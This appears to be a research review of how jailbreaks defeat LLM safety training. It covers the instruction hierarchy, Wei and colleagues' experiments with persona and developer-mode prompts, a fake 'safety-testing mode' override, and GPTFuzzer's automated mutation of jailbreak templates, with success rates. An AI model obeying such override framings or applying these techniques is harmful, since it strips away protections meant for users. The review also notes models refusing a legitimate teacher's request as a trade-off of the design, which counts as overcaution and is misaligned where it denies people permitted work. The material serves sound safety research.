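A system message can supply a safety policy, but most of what a chat model refuses comes from its training and appears in no message at all. A complete hierarchy has to say where those rules rank. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, puts the strictest of them above every message:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
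|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing in the conversation |
| System | OpenAI's rules and system messages | Root rules; OpenAI can also vary them by system message |
| Developer | Developer messages and some defaults | Any higher level |
| User | User messages and some defaults | Any higher level |
| Guideline | Defaults for matters such as style | Any of the above, even by implication |
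| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own replies | They count as information unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

In one of the document's examples, a system message announces a safety-testing mode in which the model should ignore its policies. The user then asks for something that a root rule prohibits, and the model should refuse. It doesn't have to determine whether the announcement is genuine, because even a genuine one couldn't override the rule. OpenAI also tells the model not to let a lower-ranked message change how it interprets a higher-ranked rule, including by getting it to play a different persona. The written rules therefore address both the claimed mode and the persona, though models may not always follow them.

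OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the same basic structure of fixed rules and adjustable defaults. It also acknowledges that the company's released models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Published training methods cover fewer levels of instructions than the Spec has. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for five levels and reports that earlier methods stopped at three or four. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) trains only on conflicts between system and user messages.

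### When the simulation is legitimate

The principle is easy to apply when a stranger claims to be the developer, but harder when a real developer wants a simulation. Suppose a company that teaches computer security builds an exercise with a chat model. In the developer message, the company tells the model to act as a Linux machine that an intruder has broken into, stay in character, and print only what the machine would print. Students type commands and try to work out what happened.

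When a developer has the model simulate a computer for students, the setup looks a lot like a virtual-machine jailbreak, but the instructions come through the developer's channel and their purpose is ordinary. OpenAI wants developers to have broad latitude, so the model should go along with the simulation. If a student uses sudo to become the machine's administrator, the model should print whatever a real machine would. This gives the student control of the simulated computer without changing the model's actual rules.

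Suppose a student writes that she is the author of the course and asks for the solution. Her message came through the user's channel, so it has a user's authority even if she is telling the truth. The company could have given her access by telling the model to release the solution to anyone who enters a certain code. Her authority would then come from the developer's message.

This protection depends on how the company builds its software. Wallace and colleagues warn that many developers paste outside text into the same message as their own instructions. If this company did so, the student's words would have the same authority as the developer's, and the model would have no label to distinguish the two.

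A request is harder to handle when it comes from the company itself. The company might write in its developer message that the model can print a working program for breaking into computers because the machine is imaginary, but the program would work just as well on a real computer. OpenAI's root rules forbid giving detailed, actionable steps for illicit activities that could harm people or property, even in disguised form. The model could presumably show the traces an intruder leaves behind, but could not provide the program.

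The model may therefore refuse a real teacher something she has good reason to want. The hierarchy can't make an exception for her, because a channel identifies the sender's place in the software, not what the sender intends. Anyone who builds on the model can write a developer message, and OpenAI notes that the model can't know whether a separate end user exists. Conflicts between developer and system messages may also be harder to train for. In Guo and colleagues' tests, robustness rose from 83% to 95% when users contradicted developers, but stayed at 86% when developers contradicted the system message.

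A simulation raises a different problem if the model can take actions, such as deleting files on a machine that may be real. OpenAI tells the model to assume that its actions have real effects, even when it is probably in a simulation, unless it is explicitly told otherwise. A developer can tell it otherwise, but the model may have no way to check the claim, and if the developer is mistaken, the model will damage a real machine.

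OpenAI accepts that models without restrictions can be very useful for safety testing, but it does not want a message to turn a publicly deployed model into one. Under this approach, a tester with a legitimate need gets access to a different model.

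## The 2023 experiment on why safety training fails

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI published in 2024, attributes jailbreaks to the model giving a user's message too much authority. Wei and colleagues had proposed two broader explanations in 2023. The first, competing objectives, is that a model's training to follow instructions and continue text can conflict with its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining, so a model can understand some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse.

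They designed new jailbreaks around each explanation and tested them alongside popular persona and developer-mode prompts.

### Two explanations

A model's objectives usually don't conflict. When a user asks for a recipe, a reply that follows the instruction is also safe and likely as text. A jailbreak can create a conflict by adding instructions that are harmless in themselves, such as how to format the reply. The model follows them because its training penalised refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun as instructed, a sudden refusal would be unlikely in the text the model learned from, so the model continues the reply.

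Persona prompts fit this account well. Wei and colleagues give DAN as an example, since a refusal in the assistant's usual voice would break the prompt's many instructions for playing the character. The same applies to simulated environments, since a Linux machine, for example, would not print a polite apology.

The clearest example of mismatched generalization is a request written in an encoding, a standard way to represent text as other characters. Pretraining includes enough encoded text for a large model to learn to decode it, but safety training probably includes few encoded requests. Wei and colleagues also mention other languages and unusual output formats as examples.

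"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" discusses role-play mainly as a case of competing objectives, but mismatched generalization could also explain why it works. Pretraining text includes a great deal of fiction in which criminals discuss their plans, and many records of computer sessions. If the examples in safety training are mostly direct requests to an assistant, the model may have learned to refuse only those.

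If the problem is coverage, a developer can add persona prompts to the safety training. But if the objectives compete, more examples may help, but someone can still look for a prompt that makes the model favor the other objective over safety.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) adds a third cause, a lack of robustness where safety training has some examples but too few. In practice, it would be hard to tell too few examples from none, especially when a model's training data is secret.

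### The design

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 curated requests and 317 held-out ones. The curated set combined all 16 harmful examples OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report with 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Models should be hard to jailbreak on these requests, because developers had used such examples to inform safety training. GPT-4 wrote the held-out requests, and the researchers didn't look at them until after collecting the replies, so they can't have tuned the attacks to that set.

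The researchers tried 30 ways of sending each curated request, including the bare request as a control and several deliberately weakened attacks. Four were templates from Jailbreak Chat, the two with the most votes and the two with the highest site scores on 13 April 2023. The researchers then tested the three best attacks on the held-out requests, using only GPT-4 and Claude.

The researchers labelled each of about 5,500 replies by hand as a refusal, a success or unclear. They did not grade the quality of the replies, though they thought the successful ones often looked informative.

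The omission can matter because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the loss of capability ranges from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. The success rates below measure how often safety training failed to produce a refusal, so they may overstate how much usable help an attacker would have got.

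### What the persona and developer-mode prompts did

The table gives the share of the 32 curated requests on which each prompt succeeded. AIM and Evil Confidant are persona prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Evil Confidant as the system message | 88% | 53% | not tested |
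| Developer Mode v2 | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer Mode with Rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Combination of five other techniques | 3% | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Evil Confidant had the highest score on the Jailbreak Chat site, yet it failed on every request when the researchers sent it to GPT-4 as a user message. When they sent it as a system message, it succeeded on 17 of 32 requests. GPT-4 evidently gave the system message more weight, as a hierarchy of channels requires, but it had too little protection against harmful instructions in that trusted channel.

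Claude v1.3 resisted these prompts far better than either OpenAI model. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack on it failed, but their table shows that one developer-mode prompt succeeded on 3 of the 32 requests. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play.

They also put a harmless question about a mythical creature into each template. Claude refused to answer it inside AIM and Evil Confidant, but answered it correctly inside both developer-mode prompts. It seems to have rejected the two personas regardless of the question, but to have based its response on the question itself in developer mode. One harmless question is weak evidence for this, but GPT-3.5 behaved similarly after its November 2023 update.

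On the 317 held-out requests, AIM succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. The best single attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude. When Wei and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of the three attacks worked, the rates were 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. These combined rates are the basis of the paper's headline claim of over 96% success.

The extra tries can't explain the main result, because the best single attack succeeded about 90% of the time with one try per request, on requests that both models had refused when asked directly. The researchers had also set the models to choose the most probable word each time, which removes most of the randomness.

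### What the ablations show about cause

Wei and colleagues ran ablations on two simple attacks based on competing objectives. An ablation removes or changes one part of something to find out whether that part matters.

The first attack told the model how to begin its reply. It succeeded on 7 of 32 requests to GPT-4, but on only 2 when the researchers replaced the required opening with a neutral greeting. On GPT-3.5, the same change reduced successes from 9 to 1. The second attack restricted the model's language to make refusing difficult. It succeeded on 8 requests to GPT-4, but on none when the researchers reversed the restrictions. The specific instructions therefore matter, since adding other text to the requests worked less often.

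This supports the competing-objectives explanation but doesn't rule out the other one. Safety training may have included few requests with such instructions attached. A model never trained to refuse such requests would behave the same way, even if its objectives did not otherwise conflict.

The ablation for mismatched generalization has the opposite weakness. The encoding attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 when both the request and the reply were encoded, but on less than 10% when only one was. If unfamiliar input were the whole explanation, encoding the request alone should have worked nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that a readable start to the reply helps the model refuse. This effect comes from how the model continues text, so it belongs partly to competing objectives.

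No comparable ablation exists for the persona prompts. The researchers tested them whole, so the results don't show whether AIM worked because of its character, its formatting instructions or its length. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect because they could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. They call for replications on open models.

### The argument that scale alone won't help

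Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger and training them on more data will fix neither problem. For competing objectives, they start from the training of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method they take GPT-4 to have inherited. In simplified form, that training tries to maximise

R − βD + γL

where R is the rating a reply earns, D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the model it started as, and L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The weights β and γ set how much the last two terms count. Safety is part of R, so the formula does trade it against staying close to the earlier model.

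The formula alone doesn't establish the next step in the argument, that this trade-off leaves the model open to putting text prediction ahead of safety. The same trade-off exists when someone asks a harmful question directly, and GPT-4 nearly always refused those questions. A developer could in principle rate refusals highly enough that the model refuses in the harder cases too, though it would then refuse more harmless requests. Whether a clever prompt can always make text prediction outweigh safety is an empirical question.

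The last premise, that size leaves the formula unchanged, is true, but a larger model may be better at satisfying all the formula's terms at once, for example by distinguishing a novelist's villain from a thinly disguised request. The four Jailbreak Chat templates all did worse on GPT-4 than on the smaller GPT-3.5. That comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had also given GPT-4 extensive safety training.

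A cleaner test compares sizes within one family of models. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with templates modelled on those of Wei and colleagues. They tried each of 200 requests up to ten times, with a template drawn at random from eight, some of them persona and developer-mode prompts. Larger models resisted the templates only slightly better. The success rate was 99% for the model with 0.5 billion weights, 98% for 3 billion and 94% for 7 billion. Over the same fourteenfold increase in size, the success rate of an attack that needs access to the weights fell from 99% to 73%.

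Larger size may even make models more vulnerable. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that larger models did worse against two attacks that use meaningful text, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50 between size and vulnerability. The study attributes this to larger models understanding the attack prompts better. However, models trained on more text were better at resisting harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

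These models are all far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, among which differences in safeguards probably matter more than size. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) identifies Grok and Gemini as the two susceptible models in its tests, and neither is small. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that scale alone does not solve the problem, but not that better training can't make larger models safe.

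### Does safety training keep up with capability?

The argument from mismatched generalization starts instead from the new abilities that larger models acquire. For example, GPT-3.5 could not read the requests in the encoding attack, and 91% of its replies were unclear, but GPT-4 could read them. Similarly, the combination of five techniques succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 94% on GPT-4, because the smaller model couldn't follow the instructions.

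The second premise is that safety training doesn't automatically extend to a new ability. GPT-4's results only partly support this. It answered 34% of the encoded requests, compared with 3% when asked plainly, but refused the rest. Either its safety training had partly extended to encoded requests, or OpenAI had included them in that training.

Later tests also found that safety training transferred only to a limited extent. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse some kinds of unfinished text left it more vulnerable to most other kinds. The training helped more on complete prompts than on the unfinished ones it used. The paper suggests that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's tendency to continue a text coherently, so a failure of generalization and a conflict between objectives may well occur together.

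Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, applied the hypothesis to gpt-oss-20b, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI. They reported that the success rate rose from 14.3% with a single technique to 71.4% with a combination, and interpret this as evidence that safety training covers individual techniques but not their combinations. The evidence is slight because the study used one model and 70 requests, and the percentages correspond to one and five of seven categories of harm. Adding a persona to the best pair of techniques made no difference. The result also doesn't establish that gaps in training coverage are the cause, since using several techniques at once might simply put more pressure on the model.

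Treating coverage as a matter of training data alone is also a problem. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models, each with a billion weights, from 25 collections of pretraining text. For each collection, they used three pretraining runs that differed only in the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave all the models the same safety training, with the examples in one of two random orders. They sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, took 20 replies to each, and correlated the models' non-refusal rates across the prompts.

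| What two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining text, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the pretraining text | 0.779 |

Chance in pretraining affected which jailbreaks worked much more than the choice of text did. Of 91 templates, the one that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another run in only 27% of comparisons. Gaps in the data therefore did not fully determine which jailbreaks worked. If they had, a second run on identical data should have failed on nearly the same prompts as the first. The pretraining text did affect how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half the variation.

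Mismatched generalization is consistent with this, because how far a model extends its safety training may depend on accidents of its learning. If so, a developer can't find the gaps just by listing what the safety data lacks, and has to test each new model.

The conclusion that attacks will multiply with scale also depends on developers not extending safety training to match, but they have tried to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), almost all state-of-the-art models now undergo adversarial training, which uses attacks as training examples. The report finds that models have become more robust, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

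### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues conclude from these arguments that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. A filter can't recognise a harmful request written in an encoding it can't read. They add that people may also struggle to judge disguised requests and replies without help.

The premise that a weak filter misses what it can't read is sound. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) also cites a mathematical proof that filters separate from the model have fundamental limits. But it doesn't follow that a filter must always be as capable as the model. A filter could block everything it can't read, though it would also block some harmless messages. Recognising a request for a weapon also takes less skill than designing the weapon.

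Persona and developer-mode prompts are usually in plain language, so a fairly weak filter can read them. They are hard to catch because they resemble harmless role-play. Telling the two apart takes better judgement of intent, but not necessarily the full ability of the protected model. The case for parity, where the filter is as capable as the model, is therefore stronger for disguised requests than for persona prompts. Even for disguised requests, Wei and colleagues claim only that parity may be necessary, not that it would be sufficient.

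### Preference training as the cause

Ackles and Whitson (2026) argue in *Blind Compliance* that the cause is preference training itself, in which a model learns from comparisons between replies. They claim that this training makes approval the model's main goal, ahead of truth or ethics, and that a persona jailbreak can exploit that goal by presenting refusal as a way to lose the user's approval. On this account, the jailbreak exploits preference training that has worked as intended.

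Their evidence is a close reading of one persona prompt, which gives the model's character an emotional attachment to the user. They compare the prompt's text with categories from research on coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships. They do not claim that a model feels anything. Because they did not run the prompt with and without its emotional content, their reading shows how someone designed the prompt but can't show why a model complied with it.

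The argument also has a gap, because safety training itself uses preferences, and the raters who compare replies often prefer a refusal. A model that sought their approval would refuse. The explanation works only if the model learned to seek the approval of whoever it is talking to, including users whom raters would want it to refuse. That is plausible, since users and raters would approve of the same reply in most training examples, but Ackles and Whitson don't test it.

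Some experiments fit their account. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four stages of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, using the same templates as before:

| Latest stage of training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% |
| Training on example replies | 50% |
| Preference training | 67% |
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | 90% |

Preference training raised the jailbreak success rate by 17 points. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* likewise found that models trained only on example replies were usually 10% to 40% more robust than those that also had preference training.

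But Tülu 3's largest increase, 23 points, came from a stage that rewards correct answers and involves no human approval. This fits competing objectives better, since any training that strengthens a model's tendency to complete tasks could weaken its tendency to refuse. Forgetting could also explain the increase if the later stages contain too few safety examples to maintain what the model learned earlier.

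Preference training can also make models safer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used direct preference optimization, the same type of method as in Tülu 3's preference stage, specifically against jailbreaks. It often reduced jailbreak success at least as much as the best alternative, though it made the models less helpful. The behavior being rewarded therefore seems to matter more than the use of preference training itself.

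### Predictions that would separate the explanations

The three explanations overlap, and more than one may be true. But they predict different results if a researcher were to train several copies of an open model, changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | Replace some direct requests in the safety examples with varied persona prompts | Persona jailbreaks succeed much less, including with new characters |
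| Competing objectives | Keep the safety examples the same and add training in following instructions | Persona jailbreaks succeed more, even with characters from the safety examples |
| Approval-seeking | Give the character an attachment to the user, keeping the request and length the same | The attached character succeeds more, and preference training widens the gap |

The first experiment replaces examples instead of adding them because extra refusals would also strengthen the safety objective, and competing objectives would then explain a lower success rate equally well. The second experiment needs a check for forgetting, such as a copy that gets the same amount of extra training on unrelated text. For the third, the researcher would need to compare copies with and without the preference stage, and to try preferences that reward refusing an attached character.

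Existing results cover parts of this design. Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play fits the first prediction, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what else changed in its training. The Tülu 3 results fit the second, though Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only one model at each stage. A convincing experiment would need several runs of every version, because training runs can differ widely. Among Chang and colleagues' models, about a third of the variation in failure rate came from differences between pretraining runs on the same text, and another fifth came from the order of examples in later training.

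## GPTFuzzer: automatic variation of jailbreak templates

Testing each new model requires a steady supply of templates, and the developer may already have trained the model to refuse the best-known hand-written ones. Software engineers had long used fuzzing to deal with a similar shortage of good test cases.

Barton Miller and colleagues introduced fuzzing in 1990, in a study of the reliability of Unix utilities. A fuzzer feeds a program many random or partly random inputs and records which ones make it crash. Programs often reject completely random input immediately. An image viewer, for example, will reject a file that looks nothing like an image. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, instead changes sample inputs. If a changed input makes the program run code that no earlier input had reached, AFL keeps it as a starting point for more changes.

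GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues released in 2023, applies the same cycle to jailbreak templates:

| Step | AFL | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A sample input, such as a picture file | A template written by a person |
| Selection | Prefer inputs likely to reach new code | Prefer templates that have done well or had few tries |
| Variation | Make random changes to the data | Have a language model rewrite the template |
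| Execution | Run the program on the changed input | Insert a harmful question and send the prompt to the target model |
| Retention | Keep inputs that cause a crash or reach new code | Keep templates that produce a jailbreak |

GPTFuzzer has ChatGPT rewrite the templates, because random changes to their letters would mostly produce nonsense. ChatGPT's replies vary, so a single seed template can give many variants.

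A jailbreak is also harder to recognise than a crash. Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 replies by hand and used them to train a small language model as the judge. A reply counted as a jailbreak if it contained prohibited content, even with a warning attached, but not if the model played the character and declined to give the content.

GPTFuzzer also has no equivalent of AFL's information about newly reached code. A template gets no credit for a reply that comes close to answering the question, so the search can build only on templates that have succeeded.

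### Choosing which template to vary

Each query uses one template, so the fuzzer has to divide its queries between templates that have done well and templates it has hardly tried. This is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines wants to play the one that pays best, but can only find out which one that is by playing them.

A standard solution, called the upper confidence bound, gives each template a score and picks the highest:

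score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, N is the total number of rounds, and n is the number of rounds in which the fuzzer picked this template. The second term is a bonus for templates with few tries, and the constant c scales it.

For example, suppose that after 100 rounds the fuzzer has picked template A 60 times, with an average reward of 0.50, and template B only 3 times, with an average of 0.20. With c = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the scores are

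A: 0.50 + √(9.21 / 61) = 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89

B: 0.20 + √(9.21 / 4) = 0.20 + 1.52 = 1.72

The fuzzer picks B, even though A has done better, because three tries are too few to tell how good B is. If B continues to average 0.20, its bonus shrinks, and after 16 more tries its score drops below A's.

Under this rule, the fuzzer can still concentrate on one family of templates, because the variants of a successful early seed may also do well. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a family tree, with each variant below the template it came from. The fuzzer moves down the tree, using the formula to choose a branch at each step. It sometimes stops early to choose an older template, and successes far down a branch earn a smaller reward.

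### How the human-written templates did

GPTFuzzer's seeds came from the collection by Liu and colleagues, in which nearly every template asks the model to pretend. Yu and colleagues kept 77 templates that would fit any question and could be edited to work in a single message. GPTFuzzer's results are therefore mostly about prompts derived from persona and simulated-environment templates.

The 100 questions came from two public datasets, and 86 of them were opening messages from conversations between people and a language model. The questions ranged in seriousness from robbing a bank to making someone step in excrement.

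Before any fuzzing, the researchers put every question into every template. The top-1 rate is the success rate of the best single template. The top-5 rate is the share of questions on which at least one of the best five templates succeeded.

| Model | Top-1 | Top-5 | Templates that worked, average per question | Templates that never worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 100% | 57.1 | 1 |
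| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 99% | 100% | 22.4 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20% | 47% | 0.96 | 47 |

The researchers did not report how often the models in this test answered the questions without a template, so the rates for Vicuna and ChatGPT may overstate what the templates added. This matters less for Llama 2, which Meta had given extensive safety training and which gave no harmful answer to 46 of the questions with any of the 77 templates.

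The March 2023 version of ChatGPT was much easier to jailbreak than the June version, with an average of 51.6 templates working per question, compared with 22.4 in June. The success rates of seven templates fell by more than 90 percentage points, while another template still succeeded on 99% of questions. This uneven decline fits training against particular templates better than a general improvement in recognising harmful requests, which would probably have weakened the strong templates more evenly.

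Shen and colleagues, however, found almost no change between the same two versions. They used different templates and questions, including many questions that the model would answer anyway. Yu and colleagues took their templates from a public website's collection of popular prompts, which OpenAI could easily have used in training, though neither study can confirm that it did. A small edit made one of the disabled templates work again, much as rewording did for Shen and colleagues after the November update.

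### Starting from templates that had failed

ChatGPT and Vicuna left almost no room for improvement, so Yu and colleagues ran their main fuzzing test on Llama 2. In each round, the fuzzer wrote one new template and tried it on all 100 questions. The budget of 50,000 queries therefore allowed 500 new templates. They repeated the test with four different sets of seeds:

| Seeds | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
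| No fuzzing | 20% | 47% |
| All 77 templates | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 53% | 93% |

None of the 47 templates in the last row had got Llama 2 to answer any of the 100 questions, yet the fuzzer turned them into a template that got it to answer 53. These failed templates were about as good a starting point as the ones that had worked.

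The top-5 rate of 93% is much higher than the top-1 rate of 53% because it allows five tries per question. Five templates that each worked on 41% of the questions would together reach 93% if their successes were independent.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the failed templates may have contained a workable idea in too weak a form, or that Meta may have trained Llama 2 specifically against them. The second explanation would mean that safety training had taught the model to refuse particular wordings without teaching it to refuse the same request in a new setting.

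But the way the test was run could also explain the result. The fuzzer had a large budget, the researchers reported the best of many templates, and the judge made mistakes.

#### The query budget

In another test, Yu and colleagues took the 46 questions that had resisted every human-written template and ran the fuzzer on each one separately, with at most 500 queries per question. Starting from the best five templates, the fuzzer succeeded on all 46, after 22 queries on average. Starting from the 47 failed templates, it succeeded on only 21 and used 359 queries on average. The failed templates were therefore a much worse starting point when queries were limited, but a larger budget compensated for this.

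In this separate test, the researchers omitted an important control, which was to send the bare question 500 times. Repetition alone can get Llama 2 to answer many harmful requests, so it could account for some of the 21 successes. It can't explain the 53% in the main test, because that template had only one try at each question.

Allowing more attempts also makes the comparison with human-written templates unfair, because it compares the best of about 500 templates with the best of 77. In a test on Vicuna by Nguyen and colleagues, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a fixed science-fiction template by 32 points, but it could use up to 25 replies per request and the template only one. When they limited both to five replies, which also meant running fewer separate rewriting searches, the template won by 50 points.

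The best available control for GPTFuzzer is a version with the same budget that doesn't use the scores to choose seeds. Yu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing, each starting from all 77 templates:

| How the fuzzer chose seeds | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37% | 55% |
| Each in turn | 29% | 59% |
| Bandit formula | 55% | 81% |
| Family tree | 60% | 87% |

Producing many variants and keeping the successful ones helps even with random choice, which raised the top-1 rate from 20% to 37%. Using the scores to choose added another 23 points, so how the fuzzer uses its budget matters at least as much as the budget itself.

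#### Picking the best of many

Reporting only the best template introduces another bias. Each template's success rate is measured on 100 questions, so it has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 500 templates will usually have benefited from luck. If all 500 had an underlying success rate of 38%, the best would score about 53% on average. The reported 53% may therefore be as much as 15 points too high. But this bias can't explain how templates that had never worked produced one that worked on about half the questions.

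#### Errors by the judge

Random errors by the judge are also too rare to explain the result. In validation, the judge wrongly counted 2.7% of failed jailbreaks as successes. At that rate, the best of 500 useless templates would appear to work on about 8 or 9 of the 100 questions.

Systematic errors are more worrying, because the fuzzer keeps the templates that the judge marks as successful. If the judge consistently misclassified some type of harmless reply as a jailbreak, templates that produced such replies would multiply in the pool. Nguyen and colleagues warn that choosing among many replies can amplify false positives.

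The judge may have made errors of this kind, because it was trained on ChatGPT's replies to the original templates but here scored Llama 2's replies to new ones. A judge's error rate can depend on the model it scores. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a type of safe reply, common in Claude 2.1 but rare in other models, that two judges often counted as harmful. Yu and colleagues mention finding some misclassified replies, but don't report how many of the winning templates' successes were genuine, which they could have found by checking those replies by hand.

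#### Wording or content

Even if most of the 53% is genuine, it doesn't show that Llama 2 had only learned to refuse particular wordings. After many rounds of rewriting, the successful templates may have had little in common with the originals, and a model can refuse one story and accept a very different one without having memorised the first.

Yu and colleagues also ran the fuzzer with one type of rewriting at a time, starting from all 77 templates. When it could only reword a template while keeping its meaning, the top-1 rate rose from 20% to 32%, compared with 60% when it could also change the content. Most of the gain therefore required new content or a mix of changes. Llama 2's safety training seems to have carried over to many paraphrases of the templates it refused, but much less well to new scenarios.

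This conclusion is tentative because restricting the fuzzer to one type of rewriting also reduced the variety of its templates, and each of the other four types alone did worse than all five together.

A fuzzer's success rate also depends partly on how many seeds it starts with. Yu and colleagues repeated the failed-seed test on ChatGPT and Vicuna. Starting from the three templates that had failed on ChatGPT, the fuzzer produced one that worked on all 100 questions. On Vicuna, only one template had failed, and fuzzing from it reached a top-1 rate of only about 40%. Vicuna had been the easiest of the three models to jailbreak with human-written templates, so its low rate reflects the single seed rather than better safety training.

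### A stricter version of the test

The peer-reviewed version of the work, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, has a cleaner design. The researchers chose 100 new questions on which all 77 templates had failed, both on Llama 2 and on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. The starting success rate was therefore 0% by construction. They also ran each experiment five times, and the table gives the average and standard deviation:

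| Model | Best template after fuzzing | Best five after fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 89.2% ± 0.7 | 93.1% ± 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.8% ± 3.0 | 85.0% ± 3.6 |

The Llama 2 result is close to the 2023 result, so the original was not a lucky run. The variation between runs suggests that the small differences between the four seed sets in 2023 could easily be due to chance.

The GPT-3.5 result is better evidence that safety training had focused on known templates. After the November 2023 update, the model refused many templates already in circulation, but fuzzing the old templates still produced one that worked on 89% of the questions. When the fuzzer worked on one question at a time, it succeeded on about 97 of the 100, using an average of 225 queries. Yu and colleagues put the cost at about 5 cents per question.

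A second comparison of ways to choose seeds found top-1 rates of 34% for random choice, 54% for the bandit formula, and 58% for the family tree. Using scores had a large advantage over random choice in both studies, but the family tree was only slightly better than the simpler bandit formula.

All these rates still depend on the same kind of judge. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the judge's errors can misdirect the fuzzer's search as well as distort the final count.

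### New questions and other models

A template could succeed just because it suits the 100 questions or the model used in fuzzing. To test for this, Yu and colleagues (2023) fuzzed ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, and kept a new template only if it succeeded on at least one question on each model. They then tried the best five templates on 100 new questions and on nine other models.

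| Model | Top-5 rate on new questions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Baichuan-13B | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | about 95% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | over 90% |
| Claude 2 | about 90% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | about 80% |
| Bard | 61% |
| GPT-4 | over 60% |

The templates clearly generalized beyond the original questions. They also beat every other method tested on every model. One of these methods rewrote the best human-written template without feedback from the target model, and it did about as well as the human-written templates. This agrees with the comparison of seed choices, where rewriting helped much more when the results guided it.

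The result for Claude 2 contrasts with Wei and colleagues' finding that persona prompts never worked on the earlier Claude v1.3. The comparison is loose, since the models, questions and judges all differed, and the fuzzed templates had five tries. Still, the result suggests that Claude's resistance to well-known characters didn't extend to all prompts of this kind.

Transfer also matters in practice because fuzzing a commercial model directly takes thousands of queries, and the company may notice and block the account. A template already developed on another model needs only a few queries.

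In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues tested transfer to 12 models. The best five templates succeeded on more than 80% of questions for seven models, including PaLM 2 and an older Claude. The researchers no longer list Claude 2 among the models above 80%. The templates did worst on Gemini 1.0, Google's successor to PaLM 2. The researchers suggest that Gemini had undergone extensive red teaming.

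### Reruns by other researchers

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *EasyJailbreak*, a common framework for 11 jailbreak methods, including their own version of GPTFuzzer. They used a different set of harmful requests and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the replies. Their version of GPTFuzzer succeeded on 93% of requests to Vicuna-7B, 35% to GPT-3.5, 31% to Llama-2-7B-Chat and none to the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

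For the better-protected models, these rates are far lower than the original ones. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues report a single success rate per model rather than separate top-1 and top-5 rates. Their version of the program may also have been less effective, although they say they kept the original settings. At the least, the original success rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the details of the program. The 31% on Llama 2 still supports the claim that fuzzing can get past its safety training.

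The models in the original experiments date from 2023, and the version of GPT-3.5 in the stricter test from January 2024. Later work has brought GPTFuzzer only partly up to date:

- *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) ran it on Llama-2-7B again and found that it did better when it started from 48 templates that had come out of its own earlier successes.
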